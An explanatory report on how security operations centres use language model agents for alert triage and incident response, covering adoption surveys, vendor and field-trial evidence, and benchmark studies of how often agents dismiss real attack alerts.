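# Language model agents in security incident response: uses, errors and disclosure deadlines

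## What does an incident response team do, and which parts are given to language models?

Incident response is the work of finding attacks on an organisation's computer systems, stopping them and repairing the damage. In a large organisation, it usually begins with the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the systems for attacks and handles the warnings they produce. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American non-profit, describes the SOC as "the operational focal point for incident detection, analysis, and response". Much of the work is reading and writing, and security teams now give some of it to large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

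The standard American guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This current edition replaced one from 2012, which described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents were fairly rare then, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition therefore treats preparation as ongoing work, under the headings Govern, Identify and Protect, and puts the handling of an incident under Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists a further update as future work.

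### One alert from start to finish

Suppose that at 03:12 on a Tuesday somebody signs in to a payroll clerk's account, with the right password, from a country where the company has no staff. The sign-in server records the time, user name, network address and successful result in its log, the running record that nearly every machine and program keeps. NIST calls this sign-in an event, meaning any observable occurrence that involves the organisation's computers. Nobody knows yet whether it is also an incident, which NIST defines as something that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the organisation's information or systems, or that breaks the law or its security rules.

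The log line goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store of logs from across the organisation, where detection rules check it. One rule might raise an alert whenever an account signs in from a new country outside working hours. The alert means only that something matched the rule. In a sense, the analyst who wrote the rule had already decided what the team would see. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules matching a general characteristic, which people believe widens coverage, significantly increase analysts' workload. So do rules that fail to distinguish successful malicious actions from unsuccessful ones. A login rule that fires on every wrong password would fail in this way.

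The next step is triage, in which a tier 1 analyst, often a junior one, decides whether to close the alert or escalate it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers, in which tier 1 does the first sorting, tier 2 investigates, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for intruders that no rule has caught. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) adds a fourth tier for the people who manage the centre. Our payroll alert takes the tier 1 analyst perhaps ten minutes. The analyst looks up the foreign address in a reputation service, tries to find out whether the clerk is travelling, notes the findings in a ticket and decides whether to escalate.

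Closing an alert is nearly always the right decision. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,247 alerts to test triage agents. The largest group was 433 notices of successful logins to a mail server, none of which belonged to an attack. But a closed alert may never be reviewed again, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, so the most junior person in the chain may be making the final decision.

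If the address has a bad reputation and the clerk is at home asleep, the analyst escalates to a tier 2 analyst or incident handler, who takes over. The handler works out which mail the intruder opened after signing in, whether they set up a forwarding rule, and whether the same address appears in the activity of other accounts. The traces found, such as the address, a domain or the hash of a file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), are called indicators of compromise, and the handler searches for them on other machines too. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search at this point can lead the team to underestimate the incident, which then continues unobserved elsewhere. The team declares an incident when the facts meet criteria the organisation set beforehand.

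Containment stops the attack from spreading. If the intruder has taken over a single payroll account, the handler disables it. If the intruder has reached the server that takes customers' orders, the decision may go up to the organisation's leadership. Under NIST's scheme, leadership can hold the authority over high-impact steps such as shutting down critical services. Some teams prefer to watch the intruder for a while before containing the attack. NIST advises talking to the legal department first, because the attacker may use the delay to break into more systems.

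The team then removes whatever the intruder left behind, changes passwords and restores damaged files from clean backups. The owners of each system confirm that it works normally. An after-action report records the incident, the response and the lessons. Designated people separately send any legal notice to regulators or customers, following criteria in the response plan and with management's approval. The notice may be due while the investigation is still open.

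Real cases are less orderly. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a November 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database at 03:42 and downloaded three files to it two minutes later. The server then began scanning other machines and guessing passwords, and the episode raised about 1,100 alerts. Analysts cut the server off, but the timeline of their work runs to 23 December. Analysts detected 66% of the attacks in the centre's records on the day they happened, while the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

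### How an agent works through an alert

Teams use language models mostly in the middle of this chain, to fetch logs, look up addresses, interpret the results and write up the findings. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou explain why in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, based on their team's time as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. For each alert, they had to use several tools that did not work together and carry results from one to the next by hand.

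Simpler automation has existed for years. Security software can quarantine malware or cut off an infected machine by following a fixed rule, and playbooks chain such steps together. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider this kind of automation, provided that handlers can still choose containment measures themselves. Unlike a fixed procedure, a language model agent can determine that it needs more evidence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes such a system as a generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips it with tools". The document concerns agents that go wrong during training and testing, but the description fits a SOC agent equally well.

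The model only produces text. It receives the alert, instructions and a list of available tools. To search the logs, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the search terms. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then either makes another request or gives a verdict. Researchers call this alternation of reasoning and tool use ReAct.

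Tsegai and colleagues gave their agents a small set of such tools. An agent could fetch alerts by rule, machine and time window, search the records for a user name or address, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and identify machines. For the 03:12 sign-in, an agent might request everything the clerk's account did in the past day and find an ordinary session from the office that ended at 17:40. It might then check which other accounts the foreign address had tried. Their ReAct agent could make at most five calls per alert, so its verdict depended on which searches the model chose.

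Banstola and colleagues published the trace of a real case. Their agent ran on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, which they installed inside the SOC so that no log data left the university. The alert, from 19 November 2025, reported encrypted traffic between a university machine and an outside address, and a signature tied the traffic to a known backdoor's control server. The agent proceeded as follows:

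1. It searched one SIEM, Splunk, for traffic between the two addresses.
2. It looked up the outside domain and address on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many antivirus engines. Of 95 engines, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address.
3. It searched a second SIEM, Microsoft Sentinel, for the internal address behind the university's public one.
4. It searched the records of which machine held that internal address at the time, and got a device name.
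5. It looked up the device's owner in the staff directory.
6. It wrote a report, which concluded that the machine was probably compromised and recommended cutting it off and blocking the domain.

An analyst would have done much the same. Banstola and colleagues judged the report accurate, but the agent called the domain a "confirmed" control server when fewer than a fifth of the engines had flagged it.

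The agent did worse on another ticket, where the alert reported a possible SQL injection (an attack that inserts database commands into a web request) disguised with a function called REVERSE. The agent took the signature and the VirusTotal results as strong evidence, judged the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the machine. An analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself. The request was for a picture with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. Both cases come from a trial of eight tickets run by the tool's own builders, so they illustrate how an agent proceeds but are weak evidence of how often it is right.

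### Copilots, agents that recommend and agents that act

A copilot responds to an analyst's requests. The analyst might paste in the sign-in record, ask what a field means or request a draft of the ticket, but the analyst alone decides what to look at next. An agent that recommends chooses its own searches and gives the analyst a verdict and a proposed response, as the university's system did. An agent that acts also carries out the response, for example by disabling the clerk's account. Product names are an unreliable guide to which of these a team has bought. A chat window doesn't distinguish them either, since the university's agent had one.

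*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a finer scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on its own | Review logs and respond by hand |
| 1 | Scores alerts and suggests steps | Make every decision |
| 2 | Prepares a response, such as isolating a critical server | Approve or reject it |
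| 3 | Removes phishing mail and isolates machines | Supervise, and step in on unclear cases |
| 4 | Contains an attack, starts recovery and writes the report | Audit from time to time |

They also offer a formula for how much autonomy a task should get: A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where C is the task's complexity, R is its risk, T is the analysts' trust in the system, and the λs are weights. All of them run from 0 to 1. The formula seems to be no more than a sketch, because complete trust makes the last bracket zero and so gives full autonomy however risky the task is.

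The examples at the upper levels are mostly visible interventions, such as blocking an address or isolating a machine. We think closing an alert belongs with them, although it is less visible. If an agent closes the alert for the 03:12 sign-in and nobody looks again, the intruder keeps the account. A team could easily think of such an agent as advisory because it never touches a machine. In December 2025, NIST issued a preliminary draft on AI in cyber defence that addresses who is responsible for such decisions. According to the National Law Review, organisations should assign a human owner for an AI system's actions and define who approves the defensive measures it assists with.

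### Why accuracy says little about triage

Recall and precision together describe a triage agent better than either does alone. Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent flags, and precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either number is low.

If 20 of 10,000 alerts come from attacks, an agent with 95% recall catches 19 and misses 1. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,980 harmless alerts, it raises about 100 false alarms. An agent that dismisses every alert raises no false alarms but misses all 20 attacks. One that flags only ten alerts, all of them real attacks, also raises no false alarms but misses the other ten attacks.

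| Agent | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 1% false alarm rate | 19 | 1 | about 100 | 99.0% | 16% | 0.27 |
| Dismisses everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 99.8% | undefined | 0 |
| Timid | 10 | 10 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.67 |

The useful agent has the lowest accuracy, which is the share of all alerts judged correctly. It finds 19 attacks out of 20 but scores below an agent that does no work, because harmless alerts are so common. The idle agent scores poorly on F1, but the timid agent still scores higher than the useful one, because F1 gives a missed attack and a false alarm equal weight. Few security managers would weigh them equally. A team can reasonably spend a morning reading 119 alerts to find 19 attacks, whereas ten undetected intrusions could be a disaster. Tsegai and colleagues therefore report the share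 of attacks missed alongside the share of alerts sent to analysts, and insist on reading the two together.

Real attacks can make up a smaller share of alerts in a working SOC than in the example. At the Illinois centre, network tools raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2022, and Yang and colleagues could connect only 0.01% of them to successful attacks, or one in 10,000, compared with 20 in the example. With the example's recall and false alarm rate, about one in a hundred flagged alerts would be real, and analysts would face roughly 240 to 1,340 false alarms a day. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with showing, some two decades ago, that even a very accurate detector floods its users with false alarms when attacks are rare.

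All these figures also depend on what counts as an attack. At least 27% of the Illinois alerts came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. An agent that escalates every failed attempt has very low precision if only successful break-ins count as attacks, but reasonable precision if attempts count too. A single attack can also set off many alerts. The 2021 break-in set off about 1,100, and an agent could have dismissed most of them and still alerted an analyst to the intrusion. The payroll clerk's intruder set off only one, so an agent that dismissed it would have missed the intrusion.

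## Where are these systems in use, and what do field studies show?

Most security teams now use AI somewhere in their work, usually with a person approving what it does. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) gives some of the most detailed figures, from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Of these, 40% had AI running in their SOC, 56% were evaluating or piloting it, and 4% had ruled it out. Kohgadai directs product marketing at Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, and most surveys on the subject come from companies with a similar commercial interest.

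### How many teams use AI, and how much do they let it do?

Estimates of adoption run from under 5% to 95%, mostly because the questions differ. The high figures probably include many teams whose analysts only occasionally use a chatbot. The vendor Vectra AI found that 95% of SOC teams use agents or assistants to some extent, but Techzine reports that AI handles only 17% of their workload on average. The training organisation SANS found that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow, according to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*. Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* puts the use of AI in triage at 35%, although 97% of the 450 leaders surveyed were confident that AI could do the job. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported in November that 39% of respondents to a survey by another vendor, Dropzone AI, used AI for autonomous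 investigations. The lowest figure is for AI agents for SOCs as a product category, which the analyst firm Gartner put at 1% to 5% market penetration in June 2026, according to Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*.

Kohgadai also asked the teams already using AI what they allow it to do. Of these, 13% limit it to read-only triage, 44% let it recommend actions that a person then carries out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, and 13% also let it carry out medium-risk ones. None gave it full autonomy. The four answers add up to 100%, so the last two groups are separate, and 43% in total let AI carry out at least some actions by itself. Vectra AI misreads the survey as showing that only 30% automate even low-risk actions.

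The survey also found that 57% of teams using AI require a person to review every verdict before the alert is closed. Only about 100 respondents used AI, so even if they were a random sample, the true figure could be ten points higher or lower.

A survey by the British vendor Darktrace suggests less autonomy. Only 14% of respondents said their AI could take some remedial actions independently, while 70% said it could act with human approval. In *Chapter 3* of the survey, which covers security operations, 18% of executives but only 9% of threat analysts said their AI had high autonomy. The two groups may work for different organisations, but the analysts are presumably better placed to know. Kohgadai's sample mixes leaders and practitioners, so its 43% may be somewhat high.

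In Kohgadai's survey, 30% of these teams said the AI's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, 44% said 70% to 89%, and 22% said 50% to 69%. When attacks are rare, high agreement, like high accuracy, is weak evidence that the AI can detect them.

### What Microsoft and Google offer

In 2024, Microsoft Security Copilot only assisted analysts. It summarised incidents, explained malicious scripts, turned plain-language questions into log searches and suggested response steps. By March 2026, Microsoft had included it in two of its large business subscriptions at no extra cost and added agents that start work without an analyst asking (Microsoft, 2026). One agent triages phishing reports and now also handles identity and cloud alerts. Another searches up to about 100 megabytes of security data for signs of an intrusion.

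Most of the results Microsoft gives are customer stories. Microsoft says St. Luke's University Health Network saves more than 200 analyst hours a month with the phishing agent. A large telecommunications firm used another agent on more than 40,000 data loss alerts in 90 days, and the agent picked out the most critical 10% for investigation. Microsoft doesn't explain how the hospital network counted its hours, or whether anyone checked a sample of the roughly 36,000 alerts that the agent set aside. Microsoft also cites randomised trials of the phishing agent, which are better evidence.

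Google Cloud publishes a design for a SOC agent system in which AI models search Google's own SIEM and threat intelligence through standard connectors. The design includes a human approval step. It is a blueprint for customers, so it doesn't show how many of them run such a system.

Vendors can also announce agents well before customers can use them. According to Vectra AI, a competitor, one large vendor (evidently Google) announced nine categories of agent in April 2025, but its trial in August 2026 offered only one of them, a triage and investigation agent limited to five automatic and five manual runs an hour. Other agents were in preview outside the trial. Five automatic runs an hour come to 120 a day, which would just cover the roughly 100 daily alerts of the median organisation in Kohgadai's survey, but not the 500 or more that over a quarter of the organisations receive.

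### Systems that organisations built themselves

In Kohgadai's survey, 72% of AI users had tried to build a system in-house. Of those, 46% had since retired it, replaced it with a commercial product or never got it into production. Kohgadai sells a commercial alternative and so has an interest in publishing that figure, but the figure still shows that a pilot is weak evidence of lasting use.

The simplest arrangement is to give analysts a general chatbot and let them decide how to use it. Ndichu and colleagues summarise a ten-month field study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, now an old model. In 31% of queries, the largest group, analysts asked what a command meant, and in 22% they asked for help with writing or editing. Only some of the analysts kept using it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews with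 25 practitioners. Most valued language models for reports and for summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis.

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, describe how two doctoral students spent six months in a multinational company's SOC. They worked with 18 members of its security teams to build tools that find the root cause of an alert, identify machines and write log searches. The staff were sceptical at first but became regular users. This is good evidence that they found the tools useful, but people can also get used to a tool that is sometimes wrong.

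Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the French telecom operator Orange, described one of the more autonomous systems in InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* in July 2026. The system is for the core of a 5G mobile network and divides the work among five agents. A triage agent classifies events, a context agent fetches data about the network, a third agent writes new detection rules, and a fourth proposes containment. A reviewer agent then submits each proposal to a fixed policy, written as ordinary code, which executes it, rejects it or sends it to an analyst.

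In the sample policy, a containment action goes ahead without a person only if all of these hold:

- The operator can reverse it.
- It could affect no more than 0.2% of customer traffic.
- The proposing agent's confidence is at least 90%.
- The equipment is not on a list of sensitive elements.

The code applies these limits reliably, but the proposing agent itself estimates the traffic share and the confidence. To save time and money, a conventional anomaly detector also screens activity first and passes only unusual activity to the agents, so normal-looking traffic from an intruder would never reach the language model.

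Berroubache reports that the system cut the average times to detect and respond to incidents by about 40% each. It also wrote more than 80 detection rules, and the human work per rule fell from three hours to about 15 minutes. The figures come from an internal benchmark and the operator's own incident records, with the previous system as the baseline. Berroubache does not give the number of incidents or the actual detection and response times. There is also some doubt about how long the system had been in real use, because Berroubache had described the platform in June, in CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), as still in active development, with rollout under way and faster detection as the goal. The 40% figure is best read as a company claim about an early deployment.

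By contrast, engineers at a large online platform told the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that they had replaced unconstrained agents with a more tightly bounded design, according to Vectra AI.

### Two trials in a university SOC

Independent evidence from live SOCs is scarce. The most detailed comes from Banstola and colleagues at the University of South Florida, whose agent ran on gpt-oss. They presented their first trial at a workshop of the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. Two of the researchers processed each of eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent. They alternated the order because anyone handling a ticket a second time already knows much of the answer.

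| Order | By hand (min:sec) | With the agent (min:sec) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 63:34 | 27:45 | 56% |
| Agent first (4 tickets) | 41:34 | 39:56 | 4% |
| All 8 tickets | 105:08 | 67:41 | 36% |

Banstola and colleagues report an average time saving of about 40%, slightly more than their totals support. The researchers handled each ticket both by hand and with the agent, and the order made a very large difference to the times. Comparing only the first attempt at each ticket avoids this problem. The four tickets they first did by hand took 15 minutes 53 seconds on average, and the four they first did with the agent took 9 minutes 59 seconds, or 37% less. The saving therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of the order, but this comparison uses four different tickets for each method, so a single hard case could change the result. On one ticket, the agent-assisted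 attempt took over four minutes longer than the manual one because the researcher had to decode some network traffic by hand. The researchers had also built the tool, so they knew better than a new user would how to prompt it and when to doubt it.

In a second trial, six working analysts chose to run 108 live tickets through the agent between late April and the end of July (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*). The agent ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model installed inside the university, and could look things up but not change anything. In the first four weeks, the analysts used it on only three tickets. They normally attached screenshots of every lookup to their reports, and they didn't trust the agent's text even when it was correct. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each source, which a text-only model could not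 have made up. By the last four weeks, the analysts were using the agent on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

Analysts used at least part of the agent's draft in the closing report on 91% of tickets, but they agreed with its verdict on 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%. Most of the disagreement arose because the agent was more cautious than the analysts. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one signature, for a kind of network tunnel that students often set up on their own devices. The agent had no tool that could give it this information. Analysts also overruled it on seven alerts it had called malicious, though the researchers considered only one of those a clear error by the agent.

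The figures also imply that the analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. Any missed attack would be among these tickets, and nobody outside the SOC re-examined them. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who had read the agent's reasoning could not independently judge its accuracy.

The time savings in this trial are less certain than in the first. The three heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes. Nobody had timed their manual work, so the comparison relies on their own estimates. The first analyst estimated 10 to 20 minutes for a manual ticket and the second about 15. The third estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so it's hard to tell whether this analyst saved any time. Banstola and colleagues estimate a saving of 30% to 50%. The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the agent look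 slower than it was. But the analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have chosen ones that suited it.

### What Microsoft measured among its customers

Microsoft has far more data, starting with a laboratory experiment that is now dated. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), outside participants logged in to a test system and performed four tasks: summarising an incident, analysing a script, writing an incident report and following guided response steps. Copilot improved speed and accuracy for both novices and professionals, and the time saving was 23%. Participants were randomly assigned, so the results don't simply reflect keener or better-funded people choosing Copilot. But the tasks were exercises, and participants used an early version of the product.

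Later that year, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) published the first study of live work, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*. They compared 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, across 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change among adopters after adoption and subtracts the change among non-adopters over the same period. If adopters go from 60 minutes per incident to 40 while the others go from 60 to 50, the estimated saving from the tool is 10 minutes, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

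In the third month after adoption, incidents took 30% less time to resolve than expected from the comparison. Adopters had previously averaged 58 minutes, so they saved about 17 minutes per incident. The effect was not significant in the first two months and was only just significant at the 5% level in the third. Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations need time to learn the tool.

Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, then examined four other measures, with data up to March 2025.

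| Measure | Organisations | Main result | Results under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per incident | 378 adopters and a matched group | 23% fewer | 13% to 30% fewer |
| Chance that a closed incident is reopened | 378 adopters and a matched group | 68% lower | 19% to 74% lower |
| Time to classify a data loss alert | 71 | 18% less | 20% to 30% less |
| Time to resolve a conflict between device settings | 494 | 54% less | 38% to 56% less |

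The last result is the most robust, but it concerns IT administration, such as conflicts between two policies with different password requirements. The results on alerts per incident and reopenings are closest to incident response but the least robust, as none of the alternative analyses were statistically significant at the 5% level. The 68% drop in reopenings also excludes organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents, and including them reduces the drop to 19%.

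### Did Copilot cause the gains?

Organisations choose whether to adopt Copilot, and the ones that do may be improving anyway. A security department that has just received a bigger budget might buy Copilot, hire two analysts and train everybody in the same quarter. To address this, Bono and colleagues matched each adopter with a non-adopter that looked equally likely to adopt, based on industry, country, type of organisation and number of Microsoft security licences. In the 2024 study, they also adjusted for the severity of each incident, the number of alerts in it and the product that raised them. They concede that these methods can't account for differences they couldn't observe, such as a budget increase, and that the organisations willing to pay were probably those with the most to gain. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in SOCs, likewise treats the evidence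 as early and not causal.

The 2024 study also included only organisations that had run Copilot at least 200 times, which leaves out any that tried it and lost interest. Moving the threshold to 100 or 400 runs barely changed the result, although even 100 runs suggests a fairly committed user. Microsoft now includes Copilot in its large subscriptions, so many organisations will have it without choosing to buy it, and a study of those customers could be much more convincing.

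Everyone who wrote the two live studies worked for Microsoft, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the data are the company's own customer records. This is a reason to be cautious about the work, but hardly a reason to dismiss it. Bono and colleagues published the months with no effect and the checks that weakened their results. Still, Microsoft might not have released a study with a disappointing main result.

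A more basic problem is that time to resolution also falls when an analyst wrongly closes an incident. If Copilot produces a fluent summary that makes an intrusion look harmless, and the analyst closes the case after ten minutes, that counts as a gain in the 2024 study. The drop in reopenings is the best available evidence that wrong closures don't explain the faster times, since hasty closures should sometimes be reversed when new information arrives. The data loss alerts offer some support too. Copilot users were faster only on alerts they confirmed as real violations, whereas careless dismissal would have made them faster at dismissing alerts as false alarms.

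But analysts can reopen an incident only if somebody notices the mistake. If an intruder stays quiet after the case is closed, the record shows a short resolution time and no reopening, just as it would for a harmless incident. The fall in alerts per incident is also ambiguous. Bono and colleagues take it as a sign that analysts stop attacks earlier, but an incident that an analyst closes too soon may also have collected fewer alerts. The two studies cover different periods and different sets of organisations, so the reopening figures are not a direct check on the incidents that were resolved faster in 2024. Settling the matter would require re-investigating a random sample of closed incidents without knowing which ones had involved Copilot, which neither study did.

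## How often do agents dismiss real attacks?

In one of the most detailed tests so far, agents running on a 2025 model dismissed between 40% and 70% of the alerts that belonged to an attack. Tsegai and colleagues ran the test in October 2026 on their own benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, and then built a more elaborate agent, AIDA, which dismissed only 3%. Both figures need careful handling because nearly all the attack alerts came from two detection rules, and a security team that escalated everything those two rules flagged would have beaten every agent in the study.

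### A recorded attack, replayed

ALERT-BENCH gives agents only an alert and access to a working SIEM, so they have to decide what to look up, as an analyst would. A test that also supplied the relevant evidence would skip that part of the job.

The logs come from a company simulated at the Austrian Institute of Technology. *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) describes its network, which has a mail server, a file share and an intranet site running WordPress, plus scripts that imitate employees using them. The attacker scans the network for machines and services, guesses the names of hidden directories on the web server and looks for weaknesses in WordPress. The attacker then uploads a webshell (a script that lets an outsider run commands through the web server), cracks passwords and obtains administrator rights. The researchers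 ran this attack in eight versions of the company and labelled the log lines it produced.

Tsegai and colleagues chose the version with the fewest alerts, which covers four days and ten simulated employees. They fed its logs in their original order into Wazuh, a free SIEM, whose rules raised alerts as they would have at the time. The timestamps were unchanged, so an agent could search the logs from the hours around any alert, but it could not see the labels.

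The test sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 come from the attack and 1,022 are harmless. Of the attack alerts, 126 come from directory guessing, 94 from the WordPress scan, three from the scan for services and two from the attacker's use of sudo, a command that grants administrator rights. Attack alerts make up 18% of the sample, compared with 0.01% of the alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre.

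### Five agents on one model

All five agents used OpenAI's April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 and the same search tools, but they organised the investigation differently.

| Approach | How the agent works | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Reads the alert, makes a few searches and gives a verdict | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
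| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from the dismissal rates Tsegai and colleagues report. The simplest agent did best, and the agent that missed the most attacks used over six times as much text per alert as the simplest agent. Self-Consistency sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts, which would look efficient to a manager who didn't know it had missed 122 attack alerts.

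The agents often missed different alerts. All five missed the same 26, but at least one caught each of the other 199. A team that ran all five and escalated whenever any of them raised a concern would have caught those 199, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms. So for most of the missed alerts, GPT-4.1 could get enough information from its tools to recognise an attack, and whether it did so depended on how the investigation went.

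### What went wrong in the investigations

Tsegai and colleagues kept a transcript of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring problems.

The agents' most serious error was treating an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, when it shows only that one search found no match. ReAct dismissed 69 of 70 attack alerts when none of its searches found any records, compared with 47 of 155 when at least one did. Direct-Prompt dismissed 44 of 55 and 47 of 170 in the same two situations.

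An agent can dismiss a directory-guessing attack because the attacker's tool requests a long list of page names, most of which don't exist, and may try each name only once. If the agent looks for other requests for the same page, it finds none, and the alert looks like an isolated error. AIDA later missed an attack this way. A search for all activity from the attacker's address in those two minutes would have found the scan.

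Across the five approaches, agents that found no records correctly dismissed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly dismissed 211 attack alerts. These dismissals were right 82% of the time, but 82% of all alerts in the sample were harmless, so dismissing an alert after finding no records was no more reliable than dismissing one at random.

Harder alerts may simply produce more empty searches, but one comparison suggests that the searches themselves matter. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79, so the two performed about equally well when both had records. Empty searches can't explain all 602 wrong dismissals, though, because 391 of them came after the agent had found at least some records.

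The second problem is self-review, which introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed its verdict on 95 alerts, correcting 16 errors and making 79 correct verdicts wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly added false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification reversed correct escalations, reducing the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new record since its first verdict and had only reinterpreted the same evidence.

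Finally, the agents made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five found fewer records before dismissing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Dismissal is often final, so it ought to require more checking, but nothing in the five designs required it. The search counts are weaker evidence of a fault than the other two findings, because most dismissed alerts were harmless and there may have been less to find.

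### AIDA's four roles

AIDA divides the work among four roles, three of them played by the language model. All evidence and arguments go into a shared record that no role can overwrite. One of the published cases began with an alert about a successful mail login by an employee called Rebecca Blake:

1. The Strategist chooses the searches, up to five in a round, and then commits to a verdict with the evidence for it. Here it found seven logins from one address within three minutes, considered that too fast for a person and proposed to escalate.
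2. The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software, and it records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed to run.
3. The Adversary checks the verdict against the evidence without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It objected that there were no failed logins and none from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same.
4. The Judge either decides or orders another round, up to a maximum of three. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss, it needs a positive harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search. It dismissed the alert, correctly.

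On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts and Direct-Prompt missed 91. AIDA escalated 230 alerts, of which 12 were harmless. Direct-Prompt escalated about 135, so analysts would receive about 95 more alerts with AIDA, 84 of them from the attack. AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. It took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, which would come to between $2,600 and $14,600 a day at the Illinois centre's volumes.

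The debate between the roles does not explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always correctly, but all 31 alerts were harmless. So the Strategist had already flagged all 218 attack alerts that AIDA caught, and the other two roles only reduced the false alarms, from 43 to 12. The Judge also never ordered a second round when the agents ran on GPT-4.1. A smaller experiment, in which Tsegai and colleagues removed roles one at a time, supports the same conclusion.

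| Roles used | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attack alerts as the full system while using less than a fifth as much text. The full system had a higher F1 score (0.952 against 0.917), but with so few alerts the difference could be due to chance.

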